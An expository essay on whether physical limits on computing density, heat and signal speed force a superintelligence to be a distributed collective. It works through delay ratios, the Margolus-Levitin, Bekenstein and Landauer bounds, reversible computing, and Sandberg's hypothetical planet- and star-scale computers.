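# Must a superintelligence be distributed? What limits on computing density imply for its architecture

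## The claim and what "distributed" can mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all cognitive tasks. One argument about its architecture starts from physics. Only so much computing fits in a given space, and no signal travels faster than light, so a very capable machine would consist of many separated parts that spend a good deal of time waiting for each other's signals. Some people conclude from this that a superintelligence would resemble a society more than a mind. Whether they are right matters to anyone trying to predict such a system, give it goals or switch it off, since a method that works on one agent may fail on a population of them.

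Definitions of superintelligence leave open whether it must be distributed. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) requires only an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which might run on one digital computer, "a number of interconnected computers" or cultured brain tissue. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, defines superintelligence by performance. It must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who have ten years to spend on one problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. Under this definition, a single superintelligence may be a collective of millions of running copies. The report sets the bar this high partly to avoid having to say where an individual stops and a collective begins.

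*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) is an early and thorough review of the physical limits on computers of planetary size and beyond. Every processor and memory unit has a finite size, and natural processes limit how fast it can switch. Sandberg inferred that single processors cannot keep getting more powerful indefinitely, and that intelligence "has to turn towards parallel systems", in which many elements work together. Signal delays, however, favour compact systems. The faster the elements run, the longer each delay is relative to the time an operation takes, so a fast system does best to stay small until its elements cannot be packed any closer. But a compact machine is hard to cool, although it is easy to supply with energy.

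A stronger version of the claim, the federation argument, adds a limit on cooperation. If every part has to exchange results with every other part, *n* parts need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Ten parts need 45 links and a thousand need 499,500, so at some point communication takes more effort than computation. The proposed remedy is to cut the links and split the system into independent superintelligent agents. These might start with the same knowledge and aims, and might merge again later, but a mixed population would probably perform better than identical copies. The system would then have the problem of keeping its own agents to a common purpose.

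The arithmetic is right, but it relies on the strong assumption that every part must communicate directly with every other. A telephone exchange connects a thousand subscribers with a thousand lines, and companies of a hundred thousand people function without each employee writing to all the others. The growth in the number of pairs is at least as much a reason for hierarchy as for independence.

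### The argument step by step

The argument has six steps, including the final conclusion. A "part" here means a region of the system that can compute for a while without input from the rest. Depending on the scale, it could be a chip, a building full of chips or a planet.

1. A computing element has a least size and a greatest speed.
2. A superintelligence needs more work per second than one element can do.
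3. So it needs many elements, and these occupy many places.
4. Signals between those places take time.
5. So each part acts on local information, before signals from the other parts arrive.
6. So the system is a group of agents.

Each step needs its own support, and the sections below test them in roughly this order. Physics backs the claims about size, speed and signal delay, and few people dispute them. But nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence needs, though a standard of tens of thousands of experts suggests a great deal. The human brain gets its power from billions of slow neurons, so it gives no reason to think a mind could be built from a single fast element.

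We can accept all this and still regard a superintelligence as a single system. A laptop contains billions of transistors in different places, and signals take time to travel between them, yet people think of it as one machine.

Concluding that the parts must act on local information takes a further argument, because each part could wait for the others before acting. The system would then be slow, but it would act on all its information. Delay leads the parts to act early only where waiting is worse than acting without the others' information, which depends on the task, how well it divides, and how fast the outside world is changing.

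The word "agents" introduces an assumption that is absent from the earlier steps of the argument. An agent has goals, and two parts can hold different information while pursuing the same goal. Getting from local information to a group of agents requires a further premise, such as that parts which learn different things will eventually develop different goals. That may well happen, but the speed of light does not guarantee it.

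### Steps, signals and waiting

Some work has to be done in order. Bread dough must rise before it goes into the oven, and a second baker does not make it rise any sooner. Computer scientists call this serial work, and only faster steps will shorten it. Peeling a sack of potatoes is parallel work because no potato depends on another, so ten cooks finish in about a tenth of the time. Most jobs are a mixture of the two. A limit on the speed of one computing element therefore limits how fast the serial part can be done, and adding elements speeds up only the parallel part.

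Elements that share a job have to communicate, and latency and bandwidth describe how well they can do it. Latency is the time a signal takes to get from one part to another. Bandwidth is the amount of information a link carries per second. People often call both the "speed" of a connection, but a link can do well on one and badly on the other. A van carrying a hundred 10-terabyte drives on a three-hour journey moves about 740 billion bits per second, averaged over the trip, but nothing arrives for three hours. A telephone call carries far less data per second, with almost no delay.

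The same trade-off appears at very large scales. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting at MIT about hypothetical machine intelligences that would run on the energy around giant black holes, as swarms of orbiting computers. One example swarm reaches about 3.3 light-years out from a black hole of ten million solar masses, where a computer takes some 30,000 years to complete an orbit. A courier drifting around that orbit with about a zettabyte (a billion terabytes) of data would still match the average data rate of a radio link carrying a few billion bits per second. That might be acceptable for bulk archives, but it is far too slow for a question that needs an answer.

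More links, or higher-capacity ones, will raise bandwidth, but no amount of spending can reduce latency below the distance divided by the speed of light. "You can't bribe God," as the network engineer David Clark says in a remark that Sandberg quotes.

Whether a given latency is long or short depends on what the parts could have done in the meantime. The delay ratio captures this. It is the time a signal takes to cross the system, divided by the time of one elementary step:

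delay ratio = length ÷ (signal speed × time of one step)

Two people who play chess by post, with three days for a letter and an hour's thought for a move, have a delay ratio of 72. A machine 30 metres across, with signals at the speed of light and a step every billionth of a second, has a ratio of 100, so each element could take a hundred steps before a signal from the far wall reached it. Slow the elements to one step every millionth of a second and the ratio in the same hall drops to 0.1. Nothing has moved, but the machine has in effect become a thousand times smaller. (Sandberg put the ratio for the human brain at about 1.)

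How much harm a high ratio does depends on how often a part needs something from far away before it can continue. In Sandberg's comparison, a minute's delay makes no difference to an email but ruins a frame of live video.

### Three meanings of one word

Much of the disagreement about whether a superintelligence "must be distributed" comes from the adjective, which people use for at least three different conditions.

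A system can be **spread out**, meaning only that its hardware occupies many places. A house's central heating has a boiler in the cellar, a thermostat in the hall and a radiator in every room, but signals between them arrive long before they are needed, so for practical purposes it is one system.

A system is **loosely coupled** if its parts must often act before they receive information from one another. For example, suppose two parents are heading home from different offices with dead phones, and each remembers that the family is out of milk. Both buy some, and the household ends up with twice the milk it needs, even though they want the same thing and each acts sensibly on what they know.

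A system consists of **many agents** if its parts have goals of their own that can conflict. For example, two flatmates share a heating bill, but one wants a warm flat and the other wants a low bill. Their goals can conflict even when they are sitting together and looking at the same bill.

A working phone would have solved the milk problem, but it wouldn't help the flatmates, who already know all the relevant facts. This is a fair test for telling the two conditions apart. If instant communication would remove the trouble, the system is loosely coupled, and if the trouble would persist, the system has conflicting goals. The conditions can also occur separately. Two trading programs bidding against each other on a single chip are separate agents with almost no distance between them, while the parents are miles apart but share a goal. We get little practice in making these distinctions because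 a person has one brain, with fast connections inside it and very narrow ones to other people's, and a more or less single set of aims. "One place", "one stream of information" and "one agent" therefore usually refer to the same thing.

Computer science has its own definition, which is closest to loose coupling. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978), a founding paper of the field, describes a distributed system as a collection of spatially separated processes that exchange messages. It calls a system distributed if the delay of a message is "not negligible" compared with the time between events in one process, which is the comparison the delay ratio expresses. The paper notes that even a single computer can qualify, with its control unit, memory, and input and output channels as the separate processes. By this standard a superintelligence would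 almost certainly be distributed, but so is a great deal of ordinary equipment.

Recent statements of the claim tend to shift between meanings of "distributed". *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip company Nvidia, contains a thought experiment about a superintelligent system the size of a galaxy. Messages there and back could take tens of thousands of years, which would rule out coordination in real time and leave "loosely coupled components rather than a unified 'mind'". The paper assumes that a loosely coupled system cannot be a unified mind, but does not explain how much coordination a mind requires. The example also does not apply to a system that fits on one continent, which a signal can cross in a few hundredths of a second.

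Curtis and colleagues are more careful. They suggest that latency may matter more than available power in deciding whether a swarm works as one coherent intelligence or as "a looser federation of sub-minds". Delays are about ten minutes around a star like the Sun and range from days to years around a giant black hole. However, their category of "incoherent" minds includes both clusters that merely keep loose contact and entities that compete with each other. They also record a disagreement about size, noting the contrary view that a coherent mind may have no maximum size if its internal organisation can adapt to ever longer delays.

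### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a separate distinction, common in the AI literature, between three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence gets its power from many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot in practice do at any speed, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, adds Bostrom's point that each form could eventually build the others, so they differ in what they can do directly.

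The physical argument bears most heavily on the speed form. By Bostrom's figures, as reported in the guide, digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A machine the size of a brain would therefore have a delay ratio about five times the brain's, and would have to shrink to a fifth of the width to match it. So there is good reason to make a very fast mind small, and the limit on how much computing fits into a small space then limits how much computing such a mind can have.

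The collective form avoids that limit. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, from AI Impacts, gives the example of a large accounting firm, which gets through more work than any one accountant could. The gain depends on the work being divisible, and communication between the members uses up some of it. *Superintelligence 5* compares two ways to find a fact on the internet: a person who runs at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once do only a little better than one. It concludes that a comparable fast mind could do anything a collective can do, at least as well. That is plausible if both can be built, but if physics rules out the fast mind beyond a certain size, the collective is the only one of the two available at that scale, however inefficient it is.

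Organisations also tend to be slower than their members. In the guide's example, when somebody steals chewing gum from a large shop, an employee can react at once, but the company does no new thinking. It did its thinking months or years earlier, when it decided on procedures and put someone there to carry them out. The employee acts on local information but still carries out the company's plan, which is some evidence that loosely coupled parts can keep a common purpose.

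Sandberg's turn towards parallel systems does not prove that superintelligence must take the collective form, and Sandberg did not conclude that it must. Bostrom's definition, which the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reproduces, calls for "a large number of smaller intellects", and a processor need not be an intellect, just as a neuron is not one. The human brain copes with delays by leaving quick reactions to low-level systems, which slower, higher-level systems regulate, and the person still feels like one person. Sandberg conjectured that minds with more such levels could grow much larger and tolerate much longer internal delays while staying unified at the highest level.

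## How much computing fits in a given space

The argument for a distributed superintelligence starts from the claim that a computing element has a minimum size and a maximum speed. Physicists can calculate upper limits on computing from a few constants of nature, without assuming a particular machine design. No foreseeable computer will come near these limits, and on their own they do not require a computer to have separate parts. Heat sets a much lower limit, and most of the physical case for spreading a machine out depends on this limit.

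### Energy and speed

A computer has to change state in order to compute. In quantum mechanics, a measurement can tell two states apart with certainty only if they are "orthogonal", as the 0 and 1 of a bit should be. The time a system needs to reach an orthogonal state therefore looks like a limit on how fast a bit can flip. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this time depends on the system's average energy *E*, counted from the lowest energy it can have:

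*t* ≥ *h*/4*E* = πħ/2*E*

Here *h* is Planck's constant and ħ is *h*/2π. The proof starts from the fact that any quantum state is a combination of energy levels, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state now and the state at time *t* is a weighted average of these oscillations, and it must be zero for the two states to be orthogonal. For positive *x*, cos *x* is at least 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Applying this inequality to every level shows that the overlap cannot reach zero while 4*Et*/*h* is below 1.

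A system with energy *E* can therefore make at most 2*E*/πħ such changes per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. This limit applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. The limit is half as high for a system that runs through a long series of new states.

This is a limit on computation only if every operation needs a new orthogonal state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that this assumption can fail, by describing a quantum system that performs any number of operations in sequence while passing through only about three orthogonal states. The system is in a superposition of many stages of the calculation, and this superposition moves along the sequence as a broad wave. The longer the sequence, the more operations per second the system performs per joule, with no upper limit. However, the design uses one extra quantum bit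 for each operation, so longer calculations need more hardware. Jordan concluded that a true speed limit also requires a limit on how densely information can be packed or how fast it can travel, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats this point. The result does little to weaken the case for distribution, which relies on limits to density and signal speed anyway.

### Space and memory

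The best-known limit on stored information is the Bekenstein bound. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

*I* = 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits

where *c* is the speed of light. For a mass at rest this comes to 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram per metre of radius. A proton could hold about 40 bits, and one kilogram in a one-litre ball about 1.6 × 10⁴².

Physicists still discuss what the bound covers. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) lists apparent counterexamples, such as an electromagnetic field between many parallel metal plates, or inside a very long cable coiled up in a small space. Counting the energy of the plates or the cable may rescue the bound, but the system's radius is then hard to define. According to *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), physicists widely accept a version proved by Casini, although it does not fully express the original idea that size and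 energy limit information. This uncertainty matters little here, because other constraints on a computer are far tighter.

Gravity sets a limit too. A mass *M* squeezed inside a radius of 2*GM*/*c*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, becomes a black hole. For one kilogram that radius is 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, far smaller than a proton, so collapse is no obstacle to small machines. It matters for huge ones because the black hole radius is proportional to mass, and the mass of a uniform ball grows with the cube of the ball's radius. A ball with the density of water would collapse at a radius of about 400 million kilometres, which is larger than the orbit of Mars.

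Solid matter fails long before that. Sandberg estimated that a ball of diamond's own gravity would crush its chemical bonds at a radius of about 9,800 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's. Halving the density would double the maximum radius and quadruple the mass, so a designer could get more computing by accepting longer signal delays.

### One kilogram in one litre

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) combines these limits in an imaginary computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. If all its mass is available as energy, it has *mc*² = 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, and at the Margolus-Levitin rate it performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Ordinary laptops are far slower because nearly all their energy stays in the form of mass and because they use billions of electrons to store each bit.

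Lloyd estimated the memory by counting the possible states of a kilogram of energy in a litre, rather than by using the Bekenstein bound. Modelling the contents as pure light gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. The Bekenstein bound for the same mass and volume is some 75 billion times higher. Even the lower figure requires a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd says such a computer would resemble "a little piece of the Big Bang".

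If the operations are divided evenly among the bits, each bit flips 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second. Light takes 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to cross the 10 centimetres from one side to the other. The delay ratio, which is the number of times a bit flips during that crossing, is about 8.5 × 10⁹.

Lloyd also considered a version made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and experimenters have already stored information on single nuclei. If each nucleus held one bit, and if the bits interacted through the usual electrical forces between nuclei and electrons, each could take part in about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. In a box 10 centimetres wide, the delay ratio is

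0.1 m ÷ (3 × 10⁸ m/s × 10⁻¹⁵ s) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁵

This ratio is much smaller than for the extreme machine, but still very large. To bring it down to 1, the box would have to shrink to 0.3 micrometres across, which leaves room for about 270 million bits, or 34 megabytes. The litre would hold around 4 × 10¹⁶ such boxes. At full speed, even a one-litre computer would therefore be loosely coupled on any task that kept needing data from its far side.

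Getting data in and out would also be hard. Reading 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits per second would take about 3,000 years, so Lloyd concluded that such a machine would need many input and output channels working at once.

### Why the ultimate limits allow a serial computer

Lloyd's analysis allows a powerful computer to be mostly serial, although these large delay ratios suggest that physics forces such a computer to be parallel. The limit of 2*E*/πħ applies to the total energy, however the designer divides it among logic gates (the devices that carry out single operations). If *N* gates share the energy equally, each runs at 1/*N* of the full rate, so the total is the same for ten gates as for ten billion. A designer with mostly serial work could therefore put the energy into a few very fast gates without reducing the total number of operations.

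Faster gates raise the delay ratio, so the designer would also have to compress the machine. Lloyd considered the limit of this compression, a one-kilogram black hole. It would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but on only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. Each bit would flip once every 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds, and a signal would take about a fifth of that time to travel around the horizon to the opposite side.

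| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Bits | Flips per bit per second | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mass used as energy, one litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 8.5 × 10⁹ |
| Ordinary matter, one litre | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁵ |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ | 0.2 |

Lloyd called this computation serial because of its delay ratio, although a vast number of bits flip during each step. With a ratio below 1, no region can get ahead of the others, so a black hole would have only one "part" in the sense used here.

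Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute. The answer depends on whether its radiation carries processed information out, and on a theory of quantum gravity that physicists do not yet have. A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, enough time for about 10³² operations. Still, the example shows that the ultimate limits do not by themselves force a computer to have parallel parts.

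Sandberg replied to Lloyd that practical limits on energy density, operating speed and heat would constrain computers long before this. Calculations for ordinary matter support him. By the Margolus-Levitin formula, a gate that flips 10¹⁵ times per second needs at least 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At 10¹⁶ flips per second it needs at least 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, nearly three times the energy that holds two carbon atoms together in diamond. A molecular gate that fast would break apart, so getting more than about 10¹⁵ operations per second from molecules requires more gates. White dwarf matter is about a million times denser than ordinary solids, and nuclear forces would allow much faster switching, but nobody has shown how to build a computer using either.

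Gambini, Porto and Pullin gave a deeper reason to prefer parallel machines in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005). A more accurate clock needs more mass, and too much mass in a small space becomes a black hole, so there may be a limit to how accurate a clock can be. A quantum computer that runs by an imperfect clock gradually loses the delicate quantum states it computes with. The errors get worse as more energy goes into each operation, and correcting them takes time because the corrections cannot travel faster than light. For Lloyd's one-litre machine, Gambini and colleagues calculated a limit of about 10⁴⁷ operations per second in parallel and 10⁴² in serial, so a serial machine would be a hundred thousand times slower.

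If this is right, the exception is much less useful than Lloyd's formula implies. But the result relies on unconfirmed ideas about time and quantum gravity, and it makes little difference to machines anyone might build. For a computer that stores its bits on atomic nuclei, Gambini and colleagues found a serial limit of 10³⁹ operations per second, which is only about a tenth of the parallel limit.

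### Heat

Heat would become a problem for a computer made of ordinary matter long before it reached 10⁴⁰ operations per second. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. Under the laws of motion, two different past states never lead to the same present state, so when a computer resets a bit to zero, the information about its old value has to go somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. Most ordinary logic erases information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0.

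At room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. If each of the 10⁴⁰ operations per second in Lloyd's litre of ordinary matter erased one bit, the litre would give off at least 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

In Sandberg's more modest example, a molecular computer with 10¹² bits in each cubic centimetre, all switching 10¹⁵ times per second, would release about 2.8 million watts of heat per cubic centimetre and vaporise. Yet its elements would be a micrometre apart, making it ten billion times sparser than a memory with one bit per atom.

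Making the machine larger makes cooling harder. Heat production grows with volume, and the heat has to leave through the surface. Suppose a solid ball of radius *r* produces *P* watts per cubic metre and loses heat only by glowing, as it would in space. A perfectly black surface at temperature *T* radiates σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The ball is in balance when

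(4/3)π*r*³*P* = 4π*r*²σ*T*⁴

so its largest possible radius is 3σ*T*⁴/*P*. At 1,000 kelvin, which Sandberg took as a rough maximum for molecular machinery, that is 170/*P* kilometres. A ball that produces one watt per cubic metre could be as large as an asteroid. One that produces a kilowatt per litre, about the heat of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in every litre, could have a radius of only 17 centimetres, and at 600 kelvin about 2 centimetres.

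For Sandberg's molecular computer, the formula gives a radius of about 60 nanometres. That is smaller than the gap between two of its elements, so the machine could not be a solid ball of any size.

Sandberg pointed out that a ball is the worst shape for cooling. A designer can pump liquid through the machine to carry heat out to large radiators, or break the machine up and leave space between the pieces. Both methods take up room, because pipes fill part of the volume and gaps put the computing elements further apart.

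Heat has already pushed computing towards parallel designs at the scale of a single chip. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its high power density required awkward cooling. Chip makers then turned to processors with several cores, though they were still decades away from approaching the Landauer limit. The power a circuit uses grows with its clock frequency and with the square of its voltage, and slower circuits can run at lower voltages. Two cores at half the frequency and 70% of the voltage can therefore do the work of one fast core for about half the power, provided the work divides well.

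Earley (2020) worked out in *Engines of Parsimony* that if every operation releases some fixed minimum of heat, a machine's total number of operations per second can grow only with its surface area. Beyond a certain size, a machine running at full speed can compute only in its outer shell, and the inside can at best hold memory that produces almost no heat.

Instead of leaving the inside idle, the designer could run all the elements more slowly. A ball ten times wider has a thousand times as many elements but can perform only a hundred times as many operations per second, so each element runs at a tenth of its former speed. A signal also takes ten times as long to cross the ball, so the delay ratio stays the same. Heat therefore limits how much a large machine can do, but it does not by itself raise the delay ratio. The ratio rises when the designer also wants fast elements, for instance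 because part of the work is serial or because the machine must respond quickly to outside events.

Running colder also reduces how much computing a given surface area can support. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin, but the surface radiates a hundred million times less power. Each square metre can therefore support a million times fewer erasures per second. Cold machines use scarce energy efficiently, but they have to be slow or very large.

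### What reversible computing relieves

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer keeps enough information at every step to run the step backwards, so in principle it can avoid the limit. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a reversible computer can perform any computation. It needs extra memory for intermediate results, but it can clear that memory by running parts of the calculation in reverse instead of erasing it.

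A reversible computer that produced no heat could use its entire volume for computing, but real ones face disturbances from outside. One early design represented bits with perfectly elastic billiard balls on a frictionless table. Earley quotes Bennett's estimate that even turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would alter the gravitational pull on the balls enough to randomise their motion within a few hundred collisions.

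Earley found that the best possible reversible machine lies between the two extremes. It produces less heat per step when it runs more slowly. If *N* elements together perform *R* steps per second, each runs at *R*/*N* steps per second. The heat per step is proportional to that speed, so the total heat per second is proportional to *R*²/*N*. The surface area limits the total heat and the volume limits *N*, so *R* can grow as the square root of area times volume. A machine ten times wider could perform about 316 times as many steps per second, compared with 100 times for an irreversible machine.

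Each element of the wider machine runs at about a third of its former speed, but signals take ten times as long to cross the machine, so the delay ratio roughly triples. Reversible computing lets a large machine do more, but it also makes the machine more loosely coupled as it grows.

Even a fully reversible computer gives off heat when it corrects errors, because correction turns several wrong states into one right state, which erases information. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, calculated that an error probability of ε per step adds about ε log(1/ε) bits of disorder, all of which the computer must erase, releasing the Landauer minimum of heat for each bit. The total heat therefore grows in proportion to the length of the calculation, however small ε is. At 10⁴⁰ operations per second, with one error in 10¹⁵ operations, a fully reversible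 version of Lloyd's litre of ordinary matter would still give off about 1.5 million watts. Bringing that down to about a kilowatt would take an error rate below one in 10¹⁸.

Lloyd calculated that the extreme one-litre machine would have to make fewer than about one error per ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

Some errors can be avoided by raising the energy barrier between 0 and 1. Sandberg noted that a higher barrier makes accidental flips much rarer, and in a reversible machine it uses no extra energy as long as no errors occur. With a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the chance of a thermal flip is proportional to a factor of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at 300 kelvin and 10⁻²¹ at 150 kelvin. Cosmic rays and software faults would still cause errors.

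The other unavoidable use of memory or energy is handling input from the outside world. A computer cannot undo the information it receives from a camera or microphone, because it cannot reverse the outside events that produced it. It must eventually store that information permanently or erase it. Sandberg suggested that a civilisation running inside a computer might choose to ignore its surroundings, but a superintelligence that helps or harms people cannot do so.

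Markov doubted that reversible logic would save much energy in practice. Conventional chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and in the circuits that boost signals along them, and reversible logic does not recover that energy. Experimenters have built superconducting circuits that work below the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin, but as of 2014 these did not appear to scale up.

### How far present chips are from the limits

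Markov warned more broadly against reading too much into fundamental limits. Bounds like Lloyd's are "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers", and reasonably tight ones are rare. A limit can also fail because one of its assumptions is wrong. The wavelength of the lasers used in chip making was supposed to rule out features smaller than about 70 nanometres, but engineers made 22-nanometre chips with the same lasers by distorting the masks so that the blurred image matched the intended pattern.

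Today's chips are closer to the Landauer limit than to Lloyd's bounds, but still far from it. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that AI chips perform about 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least eight bits, which the paper rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. At ten bits per operation, the Landauer limit would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly three million times more than today.

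Other estimates of the gap vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Reilly and Lloyd give about 10⁻¹⁶ joules for one operation of a modern transistor, or about 35,000 times the Landauer limit. Earley put conventional computers at around 10⁸ times the limit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares the energy a language model uses per token (a word or piece of a word) with the thermodynamic minimum and finds a gap of 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. That figure includes all the arithmetic behind the token, so it doesn't show how much more efficiently a chip could do the same arithmetic. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) notes that arithmetic operations and bit erasures are not strictly comparable.

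It is also unclear how much of the gap engineers can close with familiar technology. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a further 200-fold improvement. By contrast, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum for conventional chips at about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, the same figure Davidson and colleagues give for today's AI chips, and predicts that further gains will need new devices and materials. Such gains are at least physically possible, since *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the human brain is still 30 to 3,000 times more energy-efficient than current AI hardware.

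This large gap means that heat forces today's machines to spread out far more than physics requires, so a superintelligence built from more efficient chips might not have to be distributed. At 10¹³ operations per joule, a gigawatt of chips performs 10²² operations per second and fills many large buildings. At the Landauer limit, the same work would release about 330 watts of heat, roughly as much as a desktop computer, and a signal could cross a box of that size in under two nanoseconds. Irreversible chips will not reach this limit, because erasing a bit with exactly the minimum energy would take forever, and fast, reliable switching uses more. But a machine that used a thousand times the minimum energy would still produce only 330 kilowatts of heat, which engineers can already remove from a single room.

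## How long the parts wait for each other

Even in a single room, the parts of a superintelligence could wait many clock cycles for each other's signals. A processor running at two billion cycles per second completes one cycle in half a nanosecond, and light travels 15 centimetres in that time. A signal therefore takes at least 67 cycles to cross a room ten metres wide. This number is the room's delay ratio, which Sandberg called *S*. It is the room's width divided by the distance a signal covers in one cycle.

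The length and signal speed are usually easy to find. The step is harder to choose because most systems have several natural ones, which can give answers that differ by a factor of millions.

### Brains, chips and networks

For the brain, Sandberg used a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond, so *S* = 0.1 ÷ (100 × 0.001) = 1. Nerve signals are often slower. *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis* estimated speeds of about 3 to 60 metres per second in healthy people, which gives ratios between 2 and 33. The longest connections tend to be the fastest, so delays vary much less than distances. *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to cross between the two sides of the brain along an average insulated fibre,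 which gives a ratio of more than 25.

A longer step brings the ratio down again. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reports an estimate that nerve fibres can sustain only about seven impulses per second on average. If the step is the gap between impulses, about 140 milliseconds, the same 25-millisecond delay gives a ratio of 0.2. Sandberg's value of 1 is a reasonable middle figure, since the ratio is known only to within a factor of about ten.

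Sandberg put the ratio for 1999 microprocessors between 0.001 and 0.01. A chip one centimetre wide running at 300 million cycles per second has a ratio of 0.01 if its signals move at the speed of light. In practice they are much slower, because chip wires are thin and resist the current. *Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) calculates a delay of 155 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per millimetre for a 28-nanometre chip, which is about 2% of the speed of light. At that speed, a chip 25 millimetres wide running at two billion cycles per second has a ratio of about 8. *Limitations of performance of Exascale Applications and supercomputers they are running on* (2018) also notes that a signal can no longer cross a chip in one cycle, and that crossing a stadium-sized supercomputer can take several hundred cycles.

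Fetching data takes longer still. On Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics processor, each processing unit takes between 288 and 420 cycles to read from the cache they all share, depending on its position on the chip, according to *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026). Larger Blackwell processors consist of two pieces of silicon (dies), each with its own main memory. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured 295 nanoseconds for a read from the same die's memory and 489 nanoseconds for a read from the other's.

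Light could travel 58 metres in the extra time, so most of the delay comes from circuits that engineers could in principle improve. Placing data well also shortens the delay a great deal. When the data fitted in the cache, using the other die added only 3 nanoseconds.

For the Internet, Sandberg got a ratio of about 3, using a length of 1,000 kilometres and, by implication, a step of one millisecond. Two computers on opposite sides of the Earth are 20,000 kilometres apart, and a signal in optical fibre, at 70% of the speed of light, takes 95 milliseconds to travel between them. With a millisecond step, which suits a job in which the computers exchange messages a thousand times a second, the ratio is 95. It rises to 190 million if the step is a processor cycle, which suits a calculation that needs a number from the other computer before it can carry out its next instruction.

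| System | Length | Signal speed | Step | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm | 100 m/s | 1 ms | 1 |
| Processor, 1999 | 1 cm | speed of light | 3.3 ns | 0.01 |
| Present processor | 2.5 cm | 2% of light speed | 0.5 ns | 8 |
| Planet-wide network, millisecond steps | 20,000 km | 70% of light speed | 1 ms | 95 |
| Planet-wide network, processor cycles | 20,000 km | 70% of light speed | 0.5 ns | 1.9 × 10⁸ |

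### Zeus, Uranos and Chronos

Sandberg's 1999 review ends with sketches of three enormous computers. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It runs at 4 kelvin, where its surface can radiate only about ten billion watts, so it has to rely on reversible circuits. Its elements switch in one picosecond. The average straight line between two points on its surface is 1.33 times the radius, or 12,000 kilometres, so

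*S* = 1.2 × 10⁷ m ÷ (3 × 10⁸ m/s × 10⁻¹² s) = 4 × 10¹⁰

Uranos is a swarm of solar collectors and computers in separate orbits around a star like the Sun, at the Earth's distance. It has the same picosecond elements as Zeus, but a signal between distant elements takes 660 seconds on average. In return for the longer delays, the swarm captures far more energy than Zeus and can erase about 8 × 10⁴⁵ bits per second, some thirty trillion times as many.

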